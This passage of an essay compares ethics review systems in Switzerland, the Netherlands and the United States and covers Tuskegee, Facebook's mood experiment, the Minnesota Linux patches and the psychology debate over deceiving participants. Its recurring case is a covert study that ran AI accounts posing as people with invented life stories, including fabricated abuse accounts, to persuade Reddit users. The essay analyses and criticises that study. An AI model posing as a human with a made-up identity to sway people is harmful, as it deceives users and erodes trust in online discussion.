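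The committee has these powers only over projects covered by the Act. In 2025, researchers asked it whether 343 projects needed authorisation, and it declared that 247 were outside its jurisdiction. It offers opinions on projects outside the Act for a fee, and wrote 23 that year, but they have no legal force. A team planning a covert political experiment could therefore receive only advice from the most powerful ethics committee in the canton.

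### The American one-way rule

In the United States, federally supported research may not begin until the institution has certified that an IRB approved it, unless the research is exempt or the supporting agency has waived the requirement (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

The board's refusal also binds the university. Under *Review by Institution* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a dean can block a study the board approved but can't approve one it refused, even to get a prestigious result. At HfH, by contrast, another body within the college can allow a study the ethics committee advised against.

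No one within the university can override an IRB's veto, but the federal government, which created that veto, can bypass it. The head of an agency can waive some or all of the Common Rule for particular research if the alternative procedures are consistent with the ethical principles of the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement by a national commission. The agency must normally give advance notice and publish its reasons.

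Researchers must also get the board's approval before they change a study, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants. The board may observe the research or send someone else to do so. The institution must have procedures for reporting serious or continuing breaches to its own officials and to the government.

A board can approve a study more easily than it can refuse one. A single experienced member can approve certain minimal-risk studies and minor changes through expedited review. The board can refuse a study only through its ordinary procedure, and it must then explain the refusal in writing and give the researcher a chance to respond.

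All of this depends on whether the Common Rule covers the research in the first place.

| | Zurich faculty committee | HfH | Utrecht University | Swiss cantonal committees | American IRBs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the team submit? | No, but the committee recommends it for risky designs | Yes, if the project raises ethical questions | Yes, with some exceptions, such as most student research | Yes, for research on disease or the body | Yes, for covered research that is not exempt |
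| Must it wait? | No rule | Must consult first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can override a refusal? | The researchers | The body that approves projects | Possibly the faculty board | An appeal body, on limited grounds | Nobody at the university; an agency head can waive the rules |
| Who checks conduct? | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Nobody specified | Outside institutions, if asked | The IRB or an observer it sends |
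| Must changes go back? | Should, if a checklist "no" becomes "yes" | No separate rule | Yes, and approval lapses | Departing from the authorised plan is an offence | Yes, before the change |
| What follows a breach? | No stated sanction | No stated sanction | Possible referral up to the dean | Fine or prison | Reports to officials; loss of approval |

### Funders and journals

Ethical review at the University of Zurich is formally voluntary, but researchers have a practical reason to apply. The university acknowledges in its 2018 policy that funders and publishers often require ethical approval for deceptive research. The committee strengthens this incentive by refusing to register studies that have already begun, so a team that skips review can't get approval later.

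A negative opinion might therefore have mattered in the Reddit case. The researchers could still have run the experiment, but they would have had no approval to show a journal. Instead, they had a conditional opinion with an approval number, and an editor who saw that number could not have known that the committee lacked the power to refuse or that the researchers had disregarded its advice.

Funders can withhold money before a study begins, but they may see the approval before anyone has worked out the study's details. In Zurich, a team can register all the studies in a grant together for up to four years, including some it has not fully planned. Utrecht's committee also assesses grant proposals, but researchers still need separate approval for each study before carrying it out. A funder also has no influence over a team that doesn't need its money, and a few forum accounts and access to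 a language model can cost very little.

Journals act after the experiment, when people like Dana have already had their conversations. Journals also publish many papers that don't mention an ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined used a term such as "institutional review board". This suggests that journals don't consistently insist on a statement about ethics review. It doesn't show how often they accept unreviewed experiments, because many of those papers presumably analysed existing posts without contacting anyone.

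Ethical approval doesn't settle whether a study is acceptable either. In the same article, Retraction Watch describes researchers who reported having ethical approval for a paper based on social media posts, then retracted it after complaints from other researchers and from people with personal experience of the subject.

In the Reddit case, journals never got to decide, because the researchers gave up on publication after the public outcry. A journal can refuse to publish a covert experiment, but that won't deter someone who wants to know which arguments work and has no interest in publishing the answer.

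### The same study under each model

Suppose a university team wants to run AI accounts like nightroute, the false bus driver, on Dana's forum. The accounts will have invented life stories. The team won't tell the users or ask the moderators, although the forum bans undisclosed bots. Two months into the experiment, the team also wants to start profiling people from their old posts.

Suppose also that the reviewers reach the same view everywhere: the study may go ahead only if the moderators agree and the accounts stop inventing biographies. The team rejects both conditions. (If the reviewers had no objection, the study could run under any of the five models, so a binding committee protects the forum only as well as its members judge.)

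In **Zurich**, the checklist leads to a recommendation that the team apply to the committee for an opinion. The team can ignore the recommendation, or apply and then ignore the conditions in the opinion. When the team adds profiling, it probably doesn't need to apply again, because it already answered "yes" to the relevant questions. The committee never stops the study, though a journal might later refuse the paper.

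At HfH, the team must consult the committee and, if it rejects the advice, justify that decision in writing. The study stops if the body that approves projects sides with the committee. If that body sides with the team, the study goes ahead, but a document shows who allowed it and why.

At **Utrecht**, the full chamber reviews the plan because it involves deception, and the team must accept the conditions before recruiting anyone. The team doesn't accept them, so the study stops unless the faculty board has the power to reverse the decision and does so. If the team had accepted the conditions and begun, it would have needed a new assessment when it later decided to profile users.

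The **cantonal committee** would most likely find that it has no jurisdiction, because the team is studying political opinions in healthy people. That could change if the team tested whether the same accounts relieved depression, even though Dana might have almost the same conversation in both studies. The team would then be studying a disease, so it would need authorisation and would risk a fine or prison for starting without it.

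Under the Common Rule, if the IRB rejected a federally funded version of the experiment, no university official could approve it. But if the team used private money, the IRB might never see the plan, unless the university applied the same rules to all research or another law required review.

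## How review boards gained a veto, and cases where none applied

American review boards gained their veto in 1966, when the government made their approval a condition of research grants. Over the next fifteen years, officials and Congress strengthened the veto but also limited the studies it covered. Two well-known experiments were run on people who did not know they were taking part. The researchers' universities had boards that could refuse a study, but in each case the board concluded that the experiment was outside its authority.

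### Review as a condition of funding

In December 1965, an advisory council to the US Public Health Service resolved that the service should fund research on people only if the investigator's colleagues had first reviewed the plan. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, adopted this policy in February 1966 and extended it to all the service's research grants that July. The July text, which Stewart addressed to the heads of institutions, required a committee to consider the participants' rights and welfare, the methods of obtaining consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits before a study began (Stewart, 1966, *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*). Committee members could have no vested interest in the project.

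Stewart was unclear whether these committees decided or advised. He required "group review and decision", but also asked institutions how they would ensure that researchers followed the committee's "advice". The difference may not have mattered much in practice. Each institution had to give the government a written assurance about its system of review, and from November 1966 the service accepted no application for research on people from an institution without an approved assurance. A university that let its researchers ignore the committee therefore risked its grants, whereas no such threat backed the Zurich committee's advice.

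After 1966, a local committee could stop a funded study through its institution, and the Public Health Service could still stop one by withholding the money. Neither had power over a researcher who didn't need a grant.

The reviewers were colleagues of the researchers they reviewed, which worried officials from the start. According to the National Academies, a memorandum issued with the policy asked that a researcher's reviewers be "free to assess his judgment without placing in jeopardy their own goals".

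In December 1966, Stewart confirmed that the policy covered the behavioural and social sciences. The accompanying report was fairly lenient about research that only observes or questions people, and accepted that some of it might proceed without their knowledge. It was stricter about procedures "designed to alter the status of the individual", which reviewers had to judge clearly harmless or free of the risk of harm. A persuasion experiment tries to change what people think, so on a natural reading it would have faced the stricter test.

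### The Tuskegee study

The 1966 policy applied to grants, and so did not reach a study that the Public Health Service was running itself. In 1932, the service and the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama had begun to record how syphilis develops when nobody treats it. They enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease, and told them that they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". The researchers did not obtain informed consent. By 1943, penicillin was the treatment of choice, but they did not offer it to the men, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. (The CDC, the federal disease-control agency, ran the study in its later years.)

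The University of South Florida's *Tuskegee timeline* records that the organisers asked local doctors not to treat the men, and that in 1940 they tried to keep them from getting treatment through the military draft.

In 1968, Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, raised ethical objections to the Tuskegee syphilis study. The following year, a panel of medical experts reviewed the study and favoured continuing it. The CDC reaffirmed that the study was needed and obtained the support of local medical societies, including chapters of the American Medical Association and the National Medical Association, which represents Black doctors. The panel could only advise, but a veto would not have helped the men in the study, because the panel did not want to stop it.

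The study ended after the Associated Press reported on it in 1972. A senior health official appointed a new panel, which found the study "ethically unjustified" and in October advised stopping it. The official announced its end a month later. This panel was also advisory, but it included people from outside medicine, such as the trade union leader Barney Weeks, and it met after the study had become national news. An official can lawfully ignore such advice, but doing so may be politically very hard once the public is watching. Participants in a covert experiment can't count on public attention, since the public usually learns of the experiment afterwards, if at all.

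### From a grant condition to a law

By the early 1970s, federal officials had largely stopped describing committee review as advice. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the Public Health Service, made no grant for research on people unless an institutional committee had "reviewed and approved" the application. In May 1974 the department made this policy a federal regulation. A committee could now hold up a project by not approving it, because no department-supported activity that put people at risk could begin until a committee had approved it and the institution had certified the approval to the department.

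Congress went further that July, with the Tuskegee scandal still fresh. In the National Research Act, it ordered the department to require an "Institutional Review Board" at every institution that applied for its health research money to study people. The department could no longer drop the requirement on its own. As the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1975) quoted the Act, the board was to review biomedical and behavioural research "conducted at or sponsored by" the institution, not just the project for which it wanted a grant. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects (1978), which the Act had created, described the boards' duty in the same terms. On this reading, a privately funded experiment at a university with federal health grants needed review too.

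In 1979 the commission published the Belmont Report, which set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing risks against benefits) and justice in choosing who bears the burdens. The report gave reasons for stopping a study, including some that bear directly on covert experiments, but it gave nobody a new power to stop one. The commission thought researchers could withhold information from participants only if doing so was truly necessary, hid no more than minimal risks, and came with an adequate plan to debrief people where appropriate. The encyclopedia entry *Research Policy* describes the federal regulations as an attempt to put the Belmont principles into practice.

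The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services, issued new rules in 1981, which HHS (1983) reprinted with the Act. The rules gave boards the veto that university officials cannot override. But they applied only to research that the department conducted or funded, and they exempted several kinds of low-risk study, including many surveys. Boards therefore had a veto over less research than the 1974 Act had seemed to cover, though universities could still choose to review everything.

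Other federal agencies also funded research on people. In May 1982, a federal committee began work on a policy they could share, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (1986). This led in 1991 to the Common Rule, which let a review board block research funded by any participating agency.

The 2018 revision kept the veto but gave boards fewer occasions to use it. Many minimal-risk studies no longer need yearly re-review, and most American studies that span several institutions must rely on a single board, so a project that several boards could once have blocked may now face only one. The revision also exempted brief, harmless experiments on consenting adults. These can involve deception only if participants agreed beforehand that researchers might mislead them, so the exemption doesn't cover experiments on people like Dana, who don't know they are in one.

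### Why Swiss committees began as advisers

Swiss medical researchers designed their own committees partly to avoid the system they saw taking shape in America. In 1969 the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, a private foundation that relied heavily on drug company money, set up a commission to write guidelines for research on people. Its twenty members were all men, and two represented the pharmaceutical firms Geigy and Sandoz. In *The Missing Committees* (2021), the historian Magaly Tornay, who went through the minutes, quotes one participant as warning that if the profession did nothing, "a control body may be created by the legislature instead".

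The commission replaced "control" with "review" throughout its draft. It also deleted a sentence saying that researchers should submit any planned study to a panel, making submission optional. The final guidelines of 1970 recommended that institutions establish "advisory bodies", but few acted on this. In 1975 the academy asked five medical faculties and 44 major hospitals whether they had such bodies. Months later it had received only 13 answers, and at least four hospitals had said that they did not want one.

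As in the United States, change came through funding. In 1977, the country's main research funder announced that applications for studies on people would have to include a statement from an ethics committee. This forced researchers to consult a committee, but not to get its approval. The academy's 1981 guidelines likewise required only consultation.

In 1987, the parliament of the Swiss canton of Thurgau created the first binding ethics committee by requiring its approval for any trial on people. The year before, a scandal had broken over a local doctor and cantonal health official who had for decades tested drugs on people in a residential home without their consent. Tornay cautions against attributing the law entirely to the scandal, because the law was already in preparation and a patients' group was lobbying for similar rules across the country. Wider legal rules followed in 1993 and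 2002, but they concerned medicines.

The University of Zurich's arts and social sciences committee is much closer to the academy's early model, because researchers there still choose whether to ask it for an opinion. Legislators made ethics review binding where medical scandals had occurred, and a covert argument on a forum doesn't involve a medicine or a disease, so this gap need not have been deliberate.

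### Facebook and Cornell

In January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. For a week, it left out some posts containing positive words for one group of users and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers tested whether people's moods spread to their friends online by counting emotional words in the users' own posts.

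The effects were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about ten fewer positive words and four more negative words per ten thousand. Nobody had told them about the experiment. In the paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014, the researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined.

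One of the three authors, Adam Kramer, worked at Facebook. The other two had been at Cornell University, Jeffrey Hancock as a professor and Jamie Guillory as his graduate student at the time. Cornell's institutional review board never reviewed the experiment. In a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not the data. The board therefore concluded that he was "not directly engaged in human research" and that no review was necessary.

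Federal guidance treats a university as "engaged" in a study mainly if its staff interact with participants, obtain identifiable private information about them, or ask for their consent. Thinking up the experiment does not count as engagement. VentureBeat's *Cornell University* reports that Professor Michelle Meyer agreed with Cornell that federal policy did not require its board to review the study. So Cornell's decision was probably correct under the rules, even if the result was odd.

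The Cornell researchers' role is less clear. A university spokesman told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that they had only held initial discussions, collaborated with Facebook and analysed the results. But the paper's list of contributions credits all three authors with designing the research, a conflict that Schroeder (2016) also points out in *Why Can't We Be Friends?*. The list credits Kramer alone with analysing the data. In both accounts, Cornell's staff did not handle the data, which is the fact the board relied on.

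The authors had given the journal a different explanation, writing that the project fell outside Cornell's programme because Facebook had carried it out "for internal purposes". After the public protest, the journal's editor-in-chief published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). He called informed consent and the chance to opt out best practice in most cases, and thought it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected them. He did not retract the paper. PNAS required its authors to follow the Common Rule, but Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow it when collecting the data. The rule also did not stop academics from using such data.

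The journal had therefore adopted both the Common Rule's protections and its gap. An editor who checks only whether authors complied with a rule will accept a study that the rule doesn't cover.

A refusal from Cornell's board might not have helped the users. According to *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment*, the experiment was over before anyone consulted the board. Even an early refusal would have bound only Hancock and Guillory, so Facebook could have gone ahead without them, although it would have lost two academic co-authors and perhaps some of its reason for publishing.

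### Minnesota and the Linux kernel

Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the internet. Developers propose changes, called patches, to its core program, the kernel, and maintainers check each patch before accepting it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get dangerous code past the maintainers. They used anonymous email addresses to send patches that appeared to fix small bugs but were designed to introduce new flaws. They called these patches "hypocrite commits".

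The maintainers did not know they were being tested. In their apology, *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers explained that they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout". The Zurich team defended its secrecy in a similar way.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted the resulting paper. One reviewer briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but the others did not take it up. In November 2020 the researchers posted their abstract on Twitter, and outsiders began to object. Linderud, Torres-Arias and two colleagues wrote to the conference in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication* that the study had experimented on open-source developers with no indication of ethics approval.

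The conference chairs told the researchers to consult their university's board only at this point, about three months after the experiment had ended. The board found that the study was not human-subjects research and so fell outside its jurisdiction, and the chairs kept the paper in the programme. IEEE S&P (2021) later admitted that this had been a mistake, because researchers should get such a decision before they start.

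The board reached its finding even though the researchers had deceived identifiable people and recorded how they responded. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information, and the Minnesota researchers described their subject as the patching process. If the board accepted that description, the maintainers were part of the process, like the software. The finding also fit the custom of the field. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* notes that computer science experiments generally do not go to such boards. The board also may not have understood the experiment. The conference's committee examined the paperwork and concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail.

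People who had read the facts closely still disagreed about the study's ethics. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff, and thought that calling the study human experimentation trivialised real abuses. Another replied that somebody senior authorises those emails and that employees accept such monitoring when they take the job. René Mayrhofer, who had signed the letter to the conference, argued that wasted time is a harm and that a research group cannot judge the ethics of its own experiments. The conference committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but had "no doubt" that the study had violated people's autonomy.

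The reply to the phishing comparison seems right to me as a matter of consent, but it leaves the legal definition untouched.

In April 2021, more poor patches arrived from the same research group, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing. The university later said that these patches belonged to a separate project and that the group had sent them in good faith. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021), the department's leaders learned the details of the research on the day of the ban and immediately suspended it. They had the power to stop the experiment earlier but did not know enough about it to do so.

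Five days later, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they should have approached the community's leaders first. By then the maintainers were rechecking the university's earlier work. *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they went through 435 patches, and LWN's readers counted 85 developers who had helped. None of the deliberately flawed patches had entered the kernel. The Linux Foundation also wanted the university to ensure that future ethics reviews would normally secure the consent of the people being studied, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*.

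The ban worked because the university's researchers wanted to keep contributing to Linux. But it was crude, since it applied to people who had nothing to do with the experiment, and it came eight months after the first patches.

The conference created an ethics committee that can reject a paper whatever its technical merit, even if a university board has approved the research. The committee can act only after a study is finished. The conference's reviewers doubted that the secrecy had been necessary. They thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

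### Which failures a veto would cure

Giving an advisory committee a binding veto would make a difference only if the committee objected to the study. With a veto, the Zurich committee could have made its advice about Reddit's rules a condition of approval. The 1969 Tuskegee panel was also advisory, but it favoured the study, so a veto would have changed nothing.

The boards at Cornell and Minnesota already had a veto, but each found that it lacked jurisdiction. Making their decisions more binding would not have helped, because neither board got as far as deciding whether to approve the study. Cornell's board relied on who had handled the data, and Minnesota's on what counts as a human subject. Neither declined its case for lack of federal funding, so extending review to privately funded research, the remedy that the wording of the 1974 Act suggests, would not have been enough. To cover both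 studies, a university would have to review experiments that its staff help design, whoever runs them, and treat people as subjects when researchers deceive them to see how they react. It would also have to require the board's decision before the experiment starts.

A board would find it harder to decline to review an experiment like the one in Zurich, because the team itself dealt with the forum's users. But suppose a company ran the nightroute account, while a professor helped design the experiment and later saw only a table of results. On Cornell's reasoning, the professor would not need review, although Dana's conversation would be exactly the same. *United in Big Data?* warns that academics who work with companies may be accused of using the partnership to avoid research rules.

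A veto also doesn't help when reviewers with power and jurisdiction approve the study. At Tuskegee, the CDC could have ended the study in 1969 but decided to continue it. Today's boards may approve a covert experiment because they have no settled view of what is wrong with it. *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, published in February 2025 while the Zurich accounts were still active, asks how a board should judge automated accounts that pose as people. The board could treat the deception as a potential harm, or as something internet users should expect anyway. A board that took the second view might let nightroute go ahead, and its approval would carry more authority than the Zurich committee's opinion did. Preventing that would require clearer standards for the board, or a separate veto for someone who does not share its assumptions, such as the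 forum's moderators.

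## The debate over deceiving research participants

Psychologists have debated since the 1960s when they may deceive the people they study, and their professional associations have written rules that settle parts of that debate. Under its own procedures, the Zurich committee must use two of these sets of rules to judge whether research is acceptable, and the Reddit study met neither.

### Milgram, Baumrind and Kelman

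In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) described an experiment at Yale University in which 40 people were ordered to give a man electric shocks for mistakes in what they believed was a study of learning. The shock machine had 30 switches, labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The shocks were fake, and the man was a confederate, someone who works for the experimenter while posing as another participant. Twenty-six people continued to the last switch and 14 stopped earlier. Some became extremely tense.

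The psychologist Diana Baumrind objected in *Some thoughts on ethics of research* (1964), arguing that participants have a right to expect some concern for their welfare from the psychologist they are dealing with. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she started from a conflict of interest, because a researcher may have to balance career and science against the interests of the people being studied. But she thought research aims are seldom incompatible with participants' well-being if the experimenter takes their interests into account when planning the study.

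Milgram replied that he had not set out to cause stress and that his results had disturbed people more than his methods. A psychology textbook from Macmillan quotes him asking who would have objected "if everyone had broken off at 'slight shock'". His team had explained the deception to participants straight after the experiment, and he also had their answers to a questionnaire sent later with a report. According to Discover Magazine's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, 43% were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. Obedient and disobedient participants gave similar answers.

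The first part of this reply covers only the early sessions, because Milgram carried on once he knew how people reacted. (The survey must have included participants from later versions, since 1.3% of 40 people is about half a person.) The survey is better evidence, though participants answered it after the experimenter had reassured them that their behaviour was normal and explained why the research mattered.

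Herbert Kelman's 1967 article on deception in social psychology was more sympathetic to researchers. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, quote him conceding that many important problems "probably cannot be investigated without the use of deception". But he feared that participants would learn to distrust psychologists, so that "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes". Kelman wanted his colleagues to stop routinely deceiving people, to limit the damage when they did, and to develop methods that relied on participants' willing cooperation. One such method was role-playing, in which people knowingly act as if an invented situation were real.

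Role-playing a study can't always replace taking part in one, because people may badly misjudge their own reactions. *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) describes an experiment that compared people who only imagined being in a mildly deceptive study with people who actually took part. The real participants minded much less than the role-players expected to.

Psychologists were slow to take Kelman's advice. Deception appeared in about half the articles in a leading social psychology journal in 1968 and in 69% in 1975, before falling to between a third and two-fifths in the 1990s. Hertwig and Ortmann counted the studies in another such journal in 2002 and found that just over half used deception, but hardly any hid from people that they were in a study. Most of psychology's debate therefore concerns volunteers who knew they were in an experiment but were wrong about what it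 was testing, whereas the users of r/ChangeMyView did not know they were in one.

### Can deception wrong people without hurting them?

One argument against deception doesn't depend on anyone being upset:

1. People are entitled to decide whether to take part in research.
2. They can't make that decision if the researcher misleads them about something that would have affected it.
3. Taking the decision away from them wrongs them, whatever happens afterwards.
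4. So deception about such facts wrongs participants even if they come to no harm.

Milgram's survey is not evidence against this argument, because someone can be glad to have been in a study and still have been entitled to refuse it.

Some defenders of deception reject the third premise, or at least deny that the wrong is decisive. They weigh the wrong against the harm of leaving theories untested and social problems unstudied. On that view, the Zurich team's best defence is that the public needs to know how persuasive hidden AI can be.

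Others attack the second premise by arguing that withholding information isn't deception. The economist John Hey, whom Hertwig and Ortmann quote, saw "a world of difference" between keeping facts from participants and giving them false ones, and called only the second deception. Even Baumrind accepted that incomplete disclosure is not in itself intentional deception. Almost every experimenter, after all, withholds the hypothesis from participants. But not all psychologists draw the line there. *Forschungsethik in der Psychologie*, a teaching text from the Universität Basel, counts both withheld and false information as deception.

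Ortmann and Hertwig offer a more useful test, based on what participants take for granted. People who walk into a laboratory assume that the experiment begins when someone announces it, and that the others in the room are participants too. A researcher who exploits those assumptions misleads people without stating anything false.

Dana assumed that nobody was experimenting on her and that nightroute was a person. A forum that bans undisclosed AI comments gives its members good reason to assume both. An account with no biography would therefore also have misled her, though less badly than the invented bus driver did. This argument is weaker on a site where users expect many of the accounts to be bots.

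### Distress

Others object that deceptive studies upset some participants, that debriefing doesn't always repair this harm, and that researchers can't identify vulnerable participants beforehand. On this view, researchers who run such studies harm people who never agreed to take that risk.

Defenders of deception usually reply that participants rarely mind. In a 1988 review, the psychologist Larry Christensen concluded that participants neither felt harmed nor objected to being misled, and that some enjoyed deceptive experiments more than honest ones. Other studies have found that participants do mind. In one set of bargaining games, those who had been deceived called the experiment worthless and would not have recommended it to a friend. Ortmann and Hertwig also re-examine a survey of students that defenders often cite. On average, students who had been deceived rated their experience more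 highly than other students did. But 20% of those surveyed had been in an experiment that left them feeling, for example, very nervous, humiliated, angry or wrongly deceived, and students who had been in deceptive studies reported these feelings more often.

These findings are compatible, since the average participant may be fine while a minority is not, and the objection is about that minority. The severity of the deception matters too, and false marks on a reading test are a milder deception than an apparently injured man. Baumrind never accepted that debriefing had solved the problem. *Baumrind's Reflections on Her Landmark Ethical Analysis of Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2013) records that, about fifty years later, she still thought lasting harm to some participants likely.

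The evidence suggesting that deception does little harm comes largely from students and volunteers whom researchers could question and debrief. A forum experiment lacks that safeguard, because researchers will never find out if a made-up story of abuse distresses a reader who then closes the page.

### Whether deception spoils trust

Kelman worried that deceived participants would become suspicious, that suspicion would change how they behaved, and that they would carry it into later researchers' honest studies. Ortmann and Hertwig searched research published up to July 1999 for evidence on each of these effects.

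Participants became more suspicious as deception spread. In 21 conformity studies that reported suspicion, about one in ten participants were suspicious until the mid-1960s, compared with 40% to 60% from 1967 to 1973, though students in those years may have become more distrustful of authority in general. The figures may also be too low, because participants hide what they know. In two experiments, a confederate told people about the study in advance, and about 30% to 80% of them, depending on the condition, later denied having heard anything.

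The second step is well supported for conformity, meaning people's tendency to go along with a group. Suspicious participants conformed less in 10 of 14 studies, and most of these differences were medium or large. The other four found no significant difference.

On the third step, two careful studies found that people who have been deceived once expect to be deceived again. One, a survey of 255 psychology students, found that a single experience of deception was enough to create this expectation. In the other, researchers gave people false feedback on a reading task and then told only some of them the truth. Those who learned the truth expected to be more suspicious in future experiments, though they did not rate psychologists in general as less honest. Debriefing can therefore create the suspicion that Kelman feared, which is a problem for any ethics code that requires debriefing.

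Expecting deception doesn't always change what people do in later experiments. Nine studies gave mixed results, and the effect seemed to depend partly on how similar the earlier and later experiments were. There was little evidence that merely hearing about deceptive research contaminates later studies. Ortmann and Hertwig suggest that psychologists may have avoided the problem by recruiting beginners. In one survey of 242 American departments, 93.4% drew participants from introductory courses.

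In one reported case, a participant had a real epileptic seizure during an experiment. Three of the five other participants said they had questioned whether it was genuine and believed the experimenter and the victim had staged it. The most suspicious of them had begun studying psychology at school.

University laboratories can recruit new first-year students each autumn, but an online forum can't replace its members that way. Deception on a forum also teaches users to distrust each other, whereas deceived laboratory participants learn to distrust experimenters. People who write on r/ChangeMyView about having been raped now have readers who know that a research team invented such a story. Laboratory studies can't measure how large this harm is, and the people harmed gain nothing from the research.

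### Why economists ban deception and psychologists regulate it

Experimental economists took the argument from trust furthest. They treat deception as taboo, and in 2002 Ortmann and Hertwig thought there were probably no more than ten exceptions.

Economists typically pay people according to the choices they make in an experiment, so the results are informative only if participants believe the payment rules. Someone who suspects that the other player doesn't exist or that the money won't arrive is responding to that suspicion rather than the incentive. Economists share a reputation for honesty, so a researcher who lies gets all the benefit of a cleverer experiment while the whole profession becomes less trusted. Ortmann and Hertwig call this a moral hazard and think it explains why psychologists use deception far more often than one would expect of a supposed last resort. A flat ban removes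 the temptation because individual researchers can't decide that their own case is an exception.

Psychologists have more to lose from a ban on deception. They study behaviour such as conformity and prejudice, which people tend to correct when they know someone is watching for it, and emergencies, which seldom happen when a researcher is present. According to an article in The Psychologist, defenders regard deception as a necessary evil without which some findings would be misleading. The profession therefore permits it under certain conditions.

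The economists' ban on deception forbids false statements, but many economists accept withholding information, and participants in the natural field experiments that List describes do not know they are being studied. An economist could consistently reject nightroute's false claim of eleven years' driving and accept a covert AI account that claimed no past. The economists' example therefore better supports a flat rule against invented identities than one against secrecy.

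### The Zurich study under its committee's own standards

Under the University of Zurich's rules of procedure for the arts and social sciences committee, research is ethically acceptable "if and only if" it complies with the American Psychological Association's ethics code, the Swiss psychologists' guideline and any relevant rules of the researchers' own field. The two psychological codes apply to the whole faculty, so they apply to the Reddit team whether or not its members were psychologists.

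The current version of the American code has been in force since 2017. The Schweizerische Gesellschaft für Psychologie (the Swiss psychological society) adopted its *Ethische Richtlinien für Psychologinnen und Psychologen* in 2003. The Swiss guidelines take much of their wording from an earlier American code, but the two differ on consent.

| Requirement | American code | Swiss guideline | The Reddit study |
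|---|---|---|---|
| Omit prior consent only in listed cases | 8.05 | D19 | Fails the Swiss clause; the American one leaves a possible loophole |
| Deceive only if the expected value justifies it and no honest method would work | 8.07(a) | D20 | Fails for the invented biographies; disputed for the secrecy |
| Do not deceive people where severe distress is likely | 8.07(b) | D21 | Arguable |
| Explain the deception by the end of data collection and let people withdraw their data | 8.07(c) | D22 | Fails |
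| Promptly offer information about the study and correct misconceptions | 8.08(a) | D23 | Late, and the moderators told members first |
| Limit the risk if information must wait, and the damage if someone is hurt | 8.08(b) and (c) | D24 and D25 | Unclear, since nobody measured harm |

The American code lets psychologists omit consent for certain kinds of low-risk research, such as ordinary classroom studies, anonymous questionnaires and naturalistic observation. None of these categories fits the Reddit study, because the team intervened in conversations to change people's minds. The code also lets psychologists omit consent where "law or federal or institutional regulations" otherwise permit it. The researchers could have pointed to their committee, which they said had accepted that prior consent was impractical. But this is circular at Zurich, because the institution's own rules refer back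 to the American code.

Under the Swiss guideline, researchers may omit consent only for anonymous questionnaires, observation without manipulation and similar low-risk methods, or when higher-ranking law supports the omission. Institutional rules are not enough, and neither is a faculty committee's opinion, since it is not law. The team might have argued that Swiss law permitted the study by not regulating it, but a lack of regulation is weak support.

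Both codes allow deception only when an honest method could not have answered the question. The invented biographies fail that test even if the secrecy passes it, because the team could have stayed hidden without them. The researchers have a better defence under the clause on distress, because people come to a debate forum for disagreement and are seldom severely distressed by it. That defence is weaker for the invented stories of sexual violence, which the team could have expected some victims to read.

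The codes required the researchers to reveal the deception by the end of data collection. The team asked to debrief the forum only after it had drafted its results, so it had analysed people's data before any of them could withdraw it.

The American code also requires psychologists to follow the research plan their institution approved, which would matter if the team did change its design after the review. But this requirement applies only where approval is compulsory, and in Zurich it was not.

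The study was not ethically acceptable by the faculty's own definition. Better standards would have changed little, because the committee already had demanding ones and could not enforce them.

In the Universität Zürich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags*, the committee also advises applicants on meeting these standards. It quotes the Swiss clause on deception and asks researchers to explain any deception briefly and prominently, including to people who leave early where possible, even online. It adds that researchers who need to use a real company's name in a fake advertisement should get the company's official permission.

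A draft revision of the American code, the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), would close part of the loophole on consent. Institutional rules could still permit a study without consent, but only if researchers protected confidentiality and had no reason to expect distress or harm. Psychologists studying a community would also have to seek its leaders' permission, to ensure that all participants can give informed consent. The task force was still discussing a draft in August 2026, according to the programme for the association's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

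### Agreeing in advance to be misled

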